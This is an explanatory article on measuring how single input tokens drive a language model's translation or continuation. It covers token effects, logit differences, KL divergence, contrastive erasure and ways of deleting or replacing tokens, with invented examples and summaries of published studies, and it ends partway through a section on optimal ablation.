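# Finding which single input tokens drive a language model's translation or continuation

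## What it means for one token to drive an output

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text and uses them to choose what comes next when it writes. When it translates a sentence or continues a passage, its output depends on some parts of the input much more than on others. The most direct way to find those parts is to change only one small piece of the input, run the model again and compare the results. Researchers call this input attribution or token attribution, and also context attribution when the input is a prompt. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) describe context attribution as the study of how removing parts of a prompt changes a model's output.

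### Tokens, logits and continuations

A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark that a language model reads or writes as a single unit. A common word such as "house" is usually one token, while a rare surname may take three or four. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, and everything it reads or writes is a sequence of tokens from that vocabulary.

Given the tokens so far, the model computes one raw score, called a logit, for every token $v$ in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the logits $\ell$ into probabilities that add up to one:

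$$P(v) = \frac{\exp(\ell_v)}{\sum_{u} \exp(\ell_u)}$$

The resulting list of probabilities is the next-token distribution. It depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit doesn't change it. The ratio between the probabilities of two candidate tokens depends only on the difference between their logits.

To produce a continuation, the model takes one token from this distribution (either the most probable one or a random draw), appends it to the text and computes a fresh distribution for the next place. It repeats this until it produces a special end token or reaches a length limit. Every token it writes becomes input for the ones after it, so a small change near the start can send the whole text another way. The probability of a complete output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it; Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024),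 in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, start from this chain rule. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. For an input $X$ and an output $Y = y_1, \dots, y_n$:

$$\log P(Y \mid X) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(y_t \mid X, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

### Two ways of translating

An encoder-decoder model learns to translate from sentences paired with their translations. Its encoder processes the whole source sentence and produces a vector (a list of numbers) for each source token, which can reflect words on either side of that token. Its decoder then generates the translation one token at a time, using the encoder's vectors and the translation so far.

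A general-purpose model can translate without a separate encoder. Given a prompt such as "English: The bank was steep. French:", it produces the translation as a continuation. These models normally have only a decoder. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this design as standard and as the one behind the GPT, Gemini and Claude models. The source and translation sit in one sequence, along with tokens that belong to neither, such as "English", "French" and the colons. An experimenter can edit those tokens too, and deleting "French" may well change the output more than deleting any word of the sentence. A decoder-only model also reads in one direction, so the vector at "bank" cannot reflect "steep", which comes later.

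Most current models of both kinds are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. At each token position, a transformer holds a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to, and the model computes the logits from the last of these vectors. Within a layer, attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes attention weights, which are non-negative and add up to one, and uses them to mix vectors from the positions it can read into the current one. The other main part of a layer, the feed-forward block, works on each position separately. So in a decoder-only model, anything an earlier token contributes to the next prediction must pass through attention heads.

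### The token effect

Let $X$ be the full input, $X'$ the same input with one token edited, and $Y$ an output that stays fixed. The token effect is

$$\log P(Y \mid X) - \log P(Y \mid X')$$

In an invented example, the prompt is "English: The bank was steep. French: La", and the output of interest is the next token "rive" (riverbank), as opposed to "banque" (financial bank). The model gives "rive" a probability of 0.60 with the full prompt and 0.15 after the experimenter deletes "steep". The token effect of "steep" is ln(0.60/0.15) = ln 4, or about 1.39 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

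A positive effect means the token made the output more likely. A negative effect means it made the output less likely, and zero means this edit made no difference to this output. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use the same difference to test attribution methods. They remove the *k* pieces of input that a method scores highest and record the drop in log-probability. When *k* = 1 and each piece is a single token, that drop is the token effect.

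Because the measure is logarithmic, it tracks ratios. A fall from 0.04 to 0.01 is also ln 4, though a token at 4 percent was probably not going to appear in the text anyway. A modest effect can still change what the model writes when two candidates are close. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) give a real case from a model reasoning through a factual question. With the full context, its most probable next word was "complete", at 14.4 percent. When they deleted one earlier "and", "complete" fell to 8.5 percent and "significant" became the most probable, at 12.1 percent. The token effect was only about 0.53 nats, less than half that in the invented example.

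### Two founding papers

Two early papers gave this procedure much of its present form. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) studied classifiers rather than models that generate text. Their networks graded sentences from film reviews on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. The researchers erased one word at a time and computed the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct grade. Words such as "masterpiece" and "dreadful" had the highest scores. Some words had negative scores, meaning that erasing them made the correct grade more likely. The most extreme was "revelatory", at −0.90, in a review that begins with "flat" and whose correct grade was negative. Li and colleagues treated negative scores as a way to find words that contribute to a model's errors. They also looked for the smallest set of words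 whose removal would change a decision, and trained a second model to search for it because trying every combination takes too long.

Their scores are not in nats, and a reader should not compare them with token effects. They divide the change by the original negative log-likelihood, which is close to zero when the model is nearly certain. A fall from 0.99 to 0.35 scores above 100 on their scale and is a token effect of about 1.04 nats. (Their printed equation also has the opposite sign from their tables, in which a positive score means that erasure did harm.)

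Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2017), in *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models*, applied the idea to systems that output sequences, chiefly translators. They used a separate network to generate 100 variants of each English sentence, rather than editing one token at a time. For example, "Students said they looked forward to his class" might become "Students said they looked around to his class". They translated every variant. Then, for each word in the original translation, they fitted a logistic regression to predict whether that word appeared in a variant's translation, based on which of the original English words the variant kept. The coefficients served as estimates of how much the translated word depended on each English word. The method doesn't require access to the translator's internals, and they ran it on a commercial system, a neural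 model of their own and a human.

In one test, they built the dependency into the training data, so they knew which word should drive the output. They took about 6,000 English–French sentence pairs with informal French, put "However" in front of the English, and mixed them with a million pairs whose English did not contain the word. A model trained on this corpus translated "However, you might think this is good" with the informal "tu", and the regression tied "tu" strongly to "However". When they removed "However" and translated the sentence again, the French became formal. This one-word deletion is more direct evidence than the regression, because the two inputs differ only in the word under test, whereas the regression estimates each word's contribution from variants that differ in several words at once.

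### Intervention and observation

The token effect is a causal quantity because the experimenter sets the input. The weights, the other tokens and the scored output are the same in both runs, so any difference in probability comes from the edit, apart from small numerical noise. No hidden third factor can explain the difference, as one could if we compared existing texts with and without "steep".

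An attention weight is a different sort of evidence, because it is read off a single run without changing anything. It records one position's share of one head's mixture. A large share suggests that the position matters, but Ferrando and colleagues point out that the weights alone don't account for the size of the vectors they multiply, and a large share of a very short vector adds little. After the first layer, the vector at a position also carries information from other tokens, so a head that attends to the position of "steep" picks up some of that information too. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a 2019 finding by Jain and Wallace that one can often alter attention weights a good deal without much change in a model's output.

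Attention can give some evidence of which tokens drive an output, but its reliability varies from model to model. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that, for an example sentence, the groups of words in their neural translator's attention broadly matched the groups from their own method. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that attention weights averaged over all heads poorly predicted the effects of removing parts of the input for Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft. They got good predictions when they used a set of runs with parts of the input removed to learn how much weight to give each head.

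### Relative to an edit, an output and a text

A token's effect on an output depends on how it is measured, so different methods can give different numbers for the same token. In the invented prompt, deleting "steep" leaves a broken sentence, while replacing it with "closed" supplies evidence for the other kind of bank. Cohen-Wang and colleagues leave the token in place and block every attention head from reading it. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses a log-ratio in which the token's information drops out of the conditional probability, without deleting the token.

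A token's effect also depends on which output is measured and on the surrounding text. "Steep" has a large effect on "rive" but probably almost none on the "La" before it, because both French words for "bank" are feminine. If the sentence had been "The bank of the river was steep", deleting "steep" might have changed nothing, since "river" already makes clear which kind of bank is meant. A token effect near zero therefore shows only that this edit barely changes the output in this text, not that the model ignores the token.

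Some of the 0.53 nats for "and" may also come from side effects of deletion rather than from the loss of the word itself. Deleting a word moves every later word one place forward and can damage the grammar. Jiang and colleagues avoid deletion when they later try to suppress a word's influence, partly because of the shift in positions.

### Dependence and mechanism

A well-made edit can establish that the output depends on a token in a particular input, but not that a reader would consider the token relevant to the question. Jiang and colleagues collected words whose deletion changed a model's top prediction, then asked the same model whether deleting each one would make a difference. The Qwen models wrongly answered no for between 31.3 and 79.7 percent of the words, depending on the task. Human annotators reviewed 150 of the words that one Qwen model had wrongly dismissed and rated 87 percent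 of them superfluous to the reasoning step. The model therefore seems to have been right that most of these words were irrelevant, even though its prediction depended on them.

Asking a model how its output would change without a token is a poor substitute for removing the token and running the model again. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, added a line such as "Hint: B" to multiple-choice questions and had Qwen3-8B predict how its answer would change without the hint. It got the outcome exactly right in 8.9 percent of cases. A copy of the model trained on the results of such ablations reached 83.4 percent, so the model could learn to predict these changes, but training it required running real ablations.

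A claim about how the model uses the token goes further, because it describes what happens between input and output. Suppose that deleting "steep" lowers the log-probability of "rive" by 1.39 nats. In an encoder-decoder model, the encoder may have stored the riverside sense in the vector at "bank", and the decoder may read it from there. A decoder-only model can't use that route, because "bank" comes before "steep". Instead, an attention head at the final position might read "steep" directly, or a position in between, perhaps the full stop, might first take in the sense of the sentence and pass it on. Any of these routes could produce the same 1.39-nat drop. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the vectors inside the model, for instance by activation patching, which replaces an internal vector in one run with a vector from another.

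## Choosing what to measure in the output

In the invented prompt, deleting "steep" lowered the log-probability of "rive" by 1.39 nats. The same two runs also give the probability of every other token in the vocabulary, and the model can continue either prompt into a whole translation. An experimenter can therefore measure the effect of one edit in several ways, and an effect that is large on one measure can be zero on another.

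### Three measures on the next-token distribution

The first measure is the token effect, the fall in the log-probability of a fixed output, $\log P(Y \mid X) - \log P(Y \mid X')$. It works for an output of any length, and the researcher doesn't have to guess what the model might have written instead. However, it doesn't show where the lost probability went. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that a token's log-probability can rise because its own logit went up or because other tokens' logits went down. They wrote about replacing vectors inside a model, but the point also holds for input edits because it follows from the softmax. The measure also changes little near certainty. When a probability goes from 0.99 to 0.999, the log-probability rises by only 0.009 nats, although the odds grow about tenfold.

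The logit difference compares two candidate next tokens, $a$ and $b$:

$$\mathrm{LD}(X) = \ell_a(X) - \ell_b(X) = \log \frac{P(a \mid X)}{P(b \mid X)}$$

The effect of an edit is then $\mathrm{LD}(X) - \mathrm{LD}(X')$. A logit difference of 3.5, the average margin between two names in an experiment from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), means that one name is about 33 times as probable as the other. Anything that raises or lowers both candidates' logits equally cancels out, which lets a researcher isolate one choice. When several measures disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust this one most, partly because a transformer's layers add their contributions in the residual stream, and each contribution shifts the logit difference by a roughly fixed amount. A contribution's effect on a probability depends on the starting point, so adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability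 by 1 percentage point or by 40.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two next-token distributions over the whole vocabulary:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_X \,\|\, P_{X'}\big) = \sum_{v} P(v \mid X)\, \log \frac{P(v \mid X)}{P(v \mid X')}$$

The divergence between the model's output distributions before and after an edit can be measured without choosing a target word. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so it gives the size of a change but not its direction. Nearly any edit will produce some divergence, so *Compared to What?* (2026) compares the divergence from the edit being tested with the divergence from an edit that should make no difference.

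### Two edits on which the measures disagree

Suppose the model is predicting the word after "La" in the invented prompt. Besides "rive" and "banque", it might predict "orilla", the Spanish for riverbank, because "La" is also a Spanish article. The table gives invented probabilities for the full prompt and for two deletions. The probabilities of all other tokens total 0.27 and don't change.

| Input | "rive" | "banque" | "orilla" | Token effect on "rive" | Fall in logit difference, "rive" minus "banque" | KL divergence |
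|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.01 | | | |
| Without "steep" | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 1.39 | 2.94 | 0.64 |
| Without "French" | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 1.39 | 0 | 0.96 |

Deleting "steep" and deleting "French" lower the log-probability of "rive" by the same amount, but only deleting "steep" changes the logit difference between "rive" and "banque". Deleting "steep" turns a 5-to-1 preference for "rive" into a preference for "banque". Deleting "French" divides the probabilities of both words by four, so their ratio stays at 5 to 1. A researcher who looked only at the logit difference would conclude that "French" had no influence, even though deleting it would probably make the model write Spanish.

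The KL divergence is larger for "French", but you can't tell from the number alone that the language changed. The divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions. The formula weights each token by its original probability, so the rise of "orilla" from 0.01 to 0.55 has little effect on the result. Reversing the order changes the divergence for "French" from 0.96 to 1.95, so a report should state which order it uses.

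The logit difference can also make an irrelevant token look important. If deleting a token garbles the prompt and the model spreads its probability more evenly, the gap between "rive" and "banque" shrinks, even if the token had nothing to do with banks. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a similar false positive in experiments on internal vectors and advise checking each candidate's log-probability separately.

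Plain probability is easier to read than any of these, and within one text it ranks single-token edits in the same order as log-probability, because every edit starts from the same value. Across texts the two can disagree, because a probability that starts near zero has little room to fall. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) reports a case where the answer started at a probability of 0.03. No intervention could lower it by more than 0.03, and Zhang and Nanda missed an internal component that the logit difference detected. In another test, they restored internal vectors at each token of a subject such as "The Eiffel Tower". The last token of the subject had 4.33 times the effect of the middle ones when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference.

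Gradient methods, which estimate a token's influence from the slope of a score instead of editing the token, are sensitive to this choice even within one text. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) ranked prompt tokens by their influence on the same output token, scored by logit, log-probability, and probability. The logit and log-probability rankings had a correlation of 0.57 (1 would mean the same order), and the log-probability and probability rankings had a correlation of only 0.47. A deletion sweep gives the same ranking for log-probability and probability, which is one reason to prefer real edits when there is time to run them.

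The ranking of different kinds of edit can also depend on the measure. In *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), replacing tokens and replacing whole words made the output diverge by similar amounts, but replacing tokens lowered the probability of the actual text more.

### When several next words would be right

"Berge" is another French word for a riverbank, and it can also follow "La". If an edit moves 0.30 of probability from "rive" to "berge", the token effect on "rive" is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, even though the translation is no worse. Ferrando and colleagues treat this competition between equivalent tokens as an important limitation of input attribution for language models.

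One remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the acceptable tokens before comparing the runs. *Beyond Patching* (2026) does this for prompts where any year after a given one is correct. It takes the total probability of the two-digit endings later than the given year's and subtracts the total for the rest. This works when the researcher can list the right answers, which is rarely possible for a whole sentence.

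KL divergence compares whole output distributions, so it doesn't require a list of target words. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) recommend measuring the whole distribution for translation, using examples from Dante. For "mondo", a LLaMA 3.2 model gave high probability to one word, "world". For "priegoti ch'a la mente altrui mi rechi" (roughly, "I pray you to bring me to another's mind"), it spread its probability over several openings, each leading to a different phrasing, so scoring only one of them would have been arbitrary.

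They then tested gradient methods that track the whole distribution against methods that track one target word, on German–English translation and on predicting the last word of English passages. They blanked the tokens that each method ranked highest and recorded how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. The whole-distribution methods did significantly better in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, even though the test measured only the correct word's log-probability. So the tokens that affect the whole distribution seem to be largely the ones that a likely target depends on.

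KL divergence shrinks weak effects relative to strong ones. Liu and colleagues show that for small changes in the logits, it grows with the square of the change, so halving the shift cuts the divergence to about a quarter. A sweep that reports only KL will therefore make the strongest tokens stand out more than one that reports log-probability.

### Why this word rather than that one?

A logit difference helps a researcher explain why the model favours one word over another, rather than why it favours the first word at all. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, turned this into a general method. Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicted "barking", and an ordinary gradient method credited mostly the last word, "from". That word explains why a verb ending in "-ing" came next, but not why the verb was "barking". When they asked why the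 model predicted "barking" rather than "crying", "dog" stood out, whereas "stop" stood out when the alternative was "walking".

Their input-erasure version replaces the vector that represents token $x_i$ at the model's input with zeros. Write $x_{\neg i}$ for the input after that change, $y_t$ for the target word, $y_f$ for the alternative (the foil) and $q$ for the model's score. The contrastive effect is

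$$S_E^*(x_i) = \big[q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_t \mid x_{\neg i})\big] - \big[q(y_f \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x_{\neg i})\big]$$

This is the effect on the target minus the effect on the foil. If $q$ is a logit or a log-probability, it equals the fall in the logit difference. The result depends heavily on the foil. In the invented table, "French" scores 0 against "banque" and 5.39 against "orilla", while "steep" scores 2.94 and 1.39 respectively.

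Yin and Neubig tested the method on pairs of sentences in which grammar determines which earlier word should settle the choice. In "Katherine can't help herself", for instance, "Katherine" should favour "herself" over "himself". Contrastive erasure ranked the deciding word higher on average than ordinary erasure did in nine of the 11 kinds of pair for GPT-2, and in nine for GPT-Neo, a similar model. Both of GPT-2's exceptions involved a determiner directly before its noun, where a method that favours the preceding word will be right anyway.

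The benefit to human readers was smaller. Ten graduate students guessed which of two words GPT-2 had predicted. They were right 61.4 percent of the time with no explanation, 63.1 percent with ordinary erasure scores and 64.6 percent with contrastive ones. But they called the contrastive scores useful in 65 percent of cases, compared with 47 percent for the ordinary ones.

In a later test on text classification, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (*Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, 2023) found little difference between contrastive and non-contrastive explanations. When models classified sentences as positive or negative, the two kinds picked out almost identical words, probably because a choice between two classes is already a contrast. When models chose among five medical occupations, both kinds matched the words that people had marked about equally well. The earlier result still stands, because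 these models chose among at most eight classes and the study used gradient methods and a related technique, not erasure. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so naming the foil removes far more ambiguity. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) also compares a target with a foil in language models, and it evaluates attribution methods by editing the input. The best method is the one that flips the prediction with the fewest changes to its top-ranked tokens.

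### Scoring a fixed output or writing a new one

All the measures so far use fixed-output scoring, also called teacher forcing. The researcher feeds the model a chosen output token by token and records the probability of each token, even if the model would have written something else. In regeneration, the model writes a new output after the edit, and the researcher compares it with the original output.

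The simplest comparison is exact match, which records only whether the texts are identical. It shows directly whether a user would have seen a difference, but it misses changes in probability that leave the text the same. If the model always takes the most probable token, the text changes only when a different token becomes the most probable. A fall in the top token's probability from 0.99 to 0.60 can therefore leave the text unchanged, although the token effect is 0.50 nats. Deleting "and" in the example from Jiang and colleagues had almost the same effect, but it changed the top choice, which could also change the rest of the passage. The amount of changed text is therefore a poor measure of the original effect's size. If the model draws its tokens at random, two runs can differ without any edit, so the experimenter has to switch off the randomness or compare many samples from each prompt.

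Fixed-output scoring can be misleading too, because keeping the earlier output tokens in place can understate an input token's effect on the finished translation. Yin and Neubig looked at a model translating "I ordered a new vase and it arrived today". It had already written "J'ai commandé un nouveau vase et" and was about to choose "il" over "elle". Their contrastive gradient scores highlighted the French "nouveau vase" as well as the English "vase". If a researcher deletes the English "vase" but keeps the French words, "il" may stay probable, because the French noun still gives the gender. If the model instead regenerates the translation after the deletion, it might choose a different noun and therefore a different pronoun.

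Translation makes the results of both approaches harder to interpret, because a sentence usually has many correct translations. "La rive était escarpée" and "La berge était abrupte" both translate "The bank was steep". If an edit lowers the probability of the first, the model may only have shifted to the second. Scoring several acceptable translations helps detect this. If they all become less probable, it is less likely that the model only changed its wording.

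### Comparing two translations

Graded similarity scores give partial credit when two texts differ. BLEU measures how many sequences of one to four words a translation shares with a reference, on a scale from 0 to 100. chrF does the same with short sequences of characters, so it gives some credit when only a word's ending changes. COMET is a neural network trained on human ratings to predict translation quality. The score estimates quality if the reference is a human translation, and measures change if the reference is the model's own output before the edit.

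The two French sentences above show how inaccurate the word-matching scores can be. They share no pair of neighbouring words, so their BLEU score without smoothing is 0. The wrong translation "La banque était escarpée" shares more characters with "La rive était escarpée" than the correct alternative does, so its chrF score is higher. A learned measure such as COMET should handle synonyms better, but its score is another model's prediction and can also be wrong.

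None of these scores shows whether the output is in the right language. If "French" were removed from the invented prompt, the model could produce a perfect Spanish translation, and its BLEU score against the French reference would be close to that of nonsense. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) used BLEU and a learned error score, and also ran the FastText language identifier on the outputs. When they switched off certain attention heads, BLEU collapsed for translations out of English, and the identifier showed that the model no longer kept to the target language. The language of the output is a coarse measure, but it suits edits to tokens that name a language.

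### Which position to score

An edit to the input could affect many positions in a long translation. Averaging over a 30-token output reduces a drop of 1.39 nats at a single token to less than 0.05 nats per token. Summing over the output keeps the full drop but adds any small changes at the other 29 positions. Scoring only the first token takes little compute, but that token may be an article that the edit hardly affects.

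Lasnier and colleagues call this the token position problem. Their solution is to score the position where the two next-token distributions differ most. For a prompt $c$, an altered prompt $\tilde{c}$ and a reference translation $y$, they choose

$$i^* = \operatorname{argmax}_i\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid c, y_{<i}) \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid \tilde{c}, y_{<i})\big)$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the part of the reference before position $i$. Both runs receive the same partial translation, so any divergence comes from the prompts. The researchers then append $y_{<i^*}$ to each prompt and score the next reference token, $y_{i^*}$. Their altered prompts changed the example translations in the prompt, either to other languages or to unrelated sentences in the right language. The same rule works for one edited source token, with the original input as $c$ and the edited one as $\tilde{c}$.

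In the researchers' own comparison, the rule was convenient but not clearly better than simpler choices. For English to French in a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, using the first position identified the same two leading attention heads for the choice of language as the rule did. Position 2 and a random position gave similar leading heads. When the researchers used the heads to make models translate without instructions, the choice of position made little difference in a 12-billion-parameter model and more in smaller ones.

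Part of the explanation may be that the first word often reveals the language. The effect of editing one source word, however, may appear only where the model translates that word, so searching over positions is more useful for such edits. But the largest of 30 divergences will be well above the average even for a harmless edit. A fair comparison has to apply the same search to harmless edits, or fix the position before looking at the results.

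## Choosing how to delete or replace a token

An experimenter can remove "steep" from the prompt "English: The bank was steep. French: La" in several ways. Each also changes something else and can give a different probability for "rive".

### One word, several edits

Deleting the word leaves "The bank was. French: La". This shows how the model would respond if the user had left the word out, though the broken grammar and shifted positions may also affect "rive".

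Deletion can also alter tokens that the researcher meant to keep. If you remove the hyphen from "re-sign the contract" and retokenize the text, the model may receive the single token "resign", which means something very different. Removing the hyphen from the list of tokens keeps "re" and "sign" apart, but that sequence would be rare in ordinary text. Words that span several tokens cause a similar problem. "Passage" is two tokens for the models tested in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, and deleting "age" leaves "Pass", a different word.

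Replacing a token's embedding, the vector that represents it at the model's input, with zeros avoids the shift in positions that deletion causes. Yin and Neubig's erasure scores use this method. The change in output shows the effect of removing that embedding while every other token stays in place. However, the model doesn't normally represent a missing word with zeros. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) raises the same problem for vectors deeper in the network, where there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral.

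Replacing a token with a padding token or an unknown-word token also keeps the length the same. Padding fills out short texts so that a computer can process several at once, and the unknown-word token stands for a word outside the vocabulary. Either one could show how the model responds to a sign that a word is missing, but only if the model learned in training to treat the token as that sign. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) gives an example where the model had not learned this. A classifier gave "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowered this to 0.890, which cuts the odds from about 47 to 1 to about 8 to 1, while replacing it with "a" lowered it only to 0.977. The classifier was therefore reacting to the padding token much more than to the loss of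 a comma.

Replacing a token with a random one might give "The bank was Tuesday". This tests how well the output withstands interference at that position. One draw is unreliable because the new token could favour either meaning of "bank", so the researcher needs many draws, most of which will produce nonsense.

Replacing "steep" with a plausible word such as "closed" gives an ordinary sentence, but the fall in the likelihood of "rive" then reflects both the loss of "steep" and the meaning of "closed". This edit suits a question about a contrast, such as why the model writes "rive" when the bank is steep rather than closed. It can't show how much "steep" contributes on its own, since replacing it with "muddy" would have given a very different result.

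### Averaging over substitutes

One way to avoid depending on a single substitute is to try many and weight each by how well it fits the gap. Suppose that only four words could fill the gap in "The bank was ___":

| Word in the gap | Weight | Probability of "rive" | Weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| closed | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| empty | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| steep | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
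| muddy | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.17 |

The researcher first estimates how likely each candidate word is to fill the gap, given the rest of the text. They then put each word into the prompt, record the probability of "rive", multiply it by the word's likelihood and add up the results. The total, 0.17, is the probability of "rive" when everything except the word in the gap is known. The effect of "steep" is therefore ln(0.60/0.17), or 1.26 nats. Using "closed" as the only replacement would have given 3.40 nats, and using only "muddy" would have given −0.15.

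The averaging has to come before the logarithm. The weighted mean of the four separate effects is 2.22 nats, because "closed" makes "rive" very improbable and logarithms exaggerate small probabilities. The original word also stays in the sum, since a reader who couldn't see the gap would have to consider it too. (A vocabulary sweep, which may cover 10,000 substitutes, keeps the separate results instead of averaging them.)

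Kim and colleagues introduced this procedure for text models under the name input marginalisation. They wrote $x_{-i}$ for a text whose $i$-th token is unknown, $y$ for the classifier's output and $\tilde{x}_i$ for a candidate token from the vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$:

$$p(y \mid x_{-i}) = \sum_{\tilde{x}_i \in \mathcal{V}} p(y \mid \tilde{x}_i, x_{-i})\; p(\tilde{x}_i \mid x_{-i})$$

The weights $p(\tilde{x}_i \mid x_{-i})$ came from BERT, a model trained to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides. A token's score was the change in the base-2 log-odds of $y$. To save time, Kim and colleagues skipped every candidate with a weight of 0.00001 or less, which left an average of 791 of the 30,522 candidates. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.9999 with those from the full sum.

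In film reviews, words that people marked as neutral received an average score of 0.053, compared with 0.175 when the researchers used the padding token. Among words marked as positive, 72 percent appeared in a sentence's ten highest-scoring tokens, up from 64 percent. The method also did better in a test that replaced the top-scoring tokens and tracked the classifier's confidence. But BERT supplied both the weights and the replacements in that test, so the test probably favoured the method.

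The scores depend heavily on how the candidates are weighted. When Kim and colleagues gave every candidate the same weight, the results no longer made sense. When they trained BERT further on film reviews, the score of "film" in one example fell from 0.256 to 0.007 because BERT had learned that "film" was very likely in that gap. The classifier hadn't changed. Each score therefore partly reflects BERT's predictions, which is a drawback if the aim is to learn about the classifier.

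### Leaving the token open in a language model

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, by researchers at Argonne National Laboratory, removes the second model. It takes the weights from the same language model that produced the output. Let $p$ be the prompt, $r$ the response and $\mu$ the position of the token in question, with $p_{<\mu}$ and $p_{>\mu}$ for the parts of the prompt before and after it. The attribution score is

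$$A_\mu = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{P(r \mid p_{<\mu},\, p_{>\mu})}$$

The denominator is the probability of the response when some token occupies position $\mu$ but its identity is open. Writing $p^{(v)}$ for the prompt with token $v$ at that position, the denominator is again a weighted average:

$$P(r \mid p_{<\mu}, p_{>\mu}) = \sum_{v} P(r \mid p^{(v)})\, B(v)$$

Here $B(v)$ is the probability of $v$ given the text on both sides. A left-to-right model doesn't supply this directly, because it predicts each token only from the ones before it. Bayes' rule, which reverses a conditional probability, turns it into quantities that the model does supply:

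$$B(v) = \frac{P(v \mid p_{<\mu})\; P(p_{>\mu} \mid p_{<\mu}, v)}{\sum_{u} P(u \mid p_{<\mu})\; P(p_{>\mu} \mid p_{<\mu}, u)}$$

The numerator multiplies how well $v$ follows the text before it by how well the rest of the prompt follows $v$. For example, "a" is quite probable after "The bank was", but a full stop rarely follows "The bank was a", so "a" gets very little weight.

The formula also caps the score. The sum includes the original token, so the denominator can't be smaller than $B(p_\mu)\,P(r \mid p)$, and $A_\mu$ can't exceed $-\log B(p_\mu)$. With a weight of 0.10, "steep" can score at most 2.30 nats. A token that the rest of the prompt makes 99 percent certain can score at most 0.01 nats, even if deleting it would ruin the output. The score measures what a token adds to the rest of the prompt, so it can be low even when the output depends heavily on that token.

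A score near zero can therefore mean either that the context makes the token predictable or that the response doesn't depend on it. To distinguish these cases, the Argonne researchers calculate the entropy of $B$, which is low when only a few tokens fit the gap. In most of their models, near-zero scores went with low entropy. GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, the two oldest, had more tokens that were hard to predict from context but didn't affect the response. A negative score means that the response would be more probable, on average, if the token were unknown.

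The method needs the model's probabilities for prompt tokens as well as response tokens. These probabilities are easy to get from a model on the researcher's own computer, but often not from a commercial service. The method also assumes that they form a sensible distribution over whole texts, including the part the user wrote. This assumption seems safer for a model trained only to predict text than for one tuned to answer users, which may have become worse at predicting what users write. Because the method fills the gap with exactly one token, it doesn't consider longer alternatives.

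It also takes a lot of computation, because the model has to process the prompt and response once for every vocabulary token at every position. For GPT-2, whose vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, a 30-token prompt takes about 1.5 million runs. The researchers suggest limiting the sum to the most probable tokens but had not yet tried it. Kim and colleagues found that under 3 percent of the vocabulary was enough, which suggests that it would work.

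The researchers tested the score on seven prompts and eight models (137 million to 1.7 billion parameters). One prompt contained a passage about the Cassini space probe and asked when it was launched. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave a muddled reply that included the right year, 1997. The "age" in "Passage" had a negative score, and the model gave more weight to "entence", as in "Sentence". Changing "Passage" to "Sentence" confirmed what the score had suggested, as the model's reply then began "The answer is 1997". The nonsense word "Passentence" produced the same reply.

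The researchers also compared the score with five other attribution methods on six of the models. They report that it did better than the others or came close in most cases. The comparison used only seven prompts, which is too few to establish a ranking. The tests also removed or replaced tokens, so their results depend on the choice of edit, which is what the method is meant to improve.

### When the replacement adds false information

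Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which a replacement can harm a model's performance. It can delete information, such as the fact that the bank is steep. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. Replacing "steep" with "closed" makes the model process the sentence as one about a different kind of bank. "Tuesday" conflicts with the surrounding words and may put the model into a state that never occurred in training. Only the harm from deletion shows how important the original information was.

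Their remedy is to search for the replacement that does the least harm. Let $M(x)$ be the model's output on text $x$, $M(x, a)$ its output when the vector $a$ replaces the part under study, and $L$ a measure of how far apart two outputs are, such as the KL divergence. For texts drawn from a collection $D$, the optimal constant is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\, L\big(M(x, a),\, M(x)\big)$$

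They start from the average value of the vector and adjust it by gradient descent, the method that also trains neural networks.

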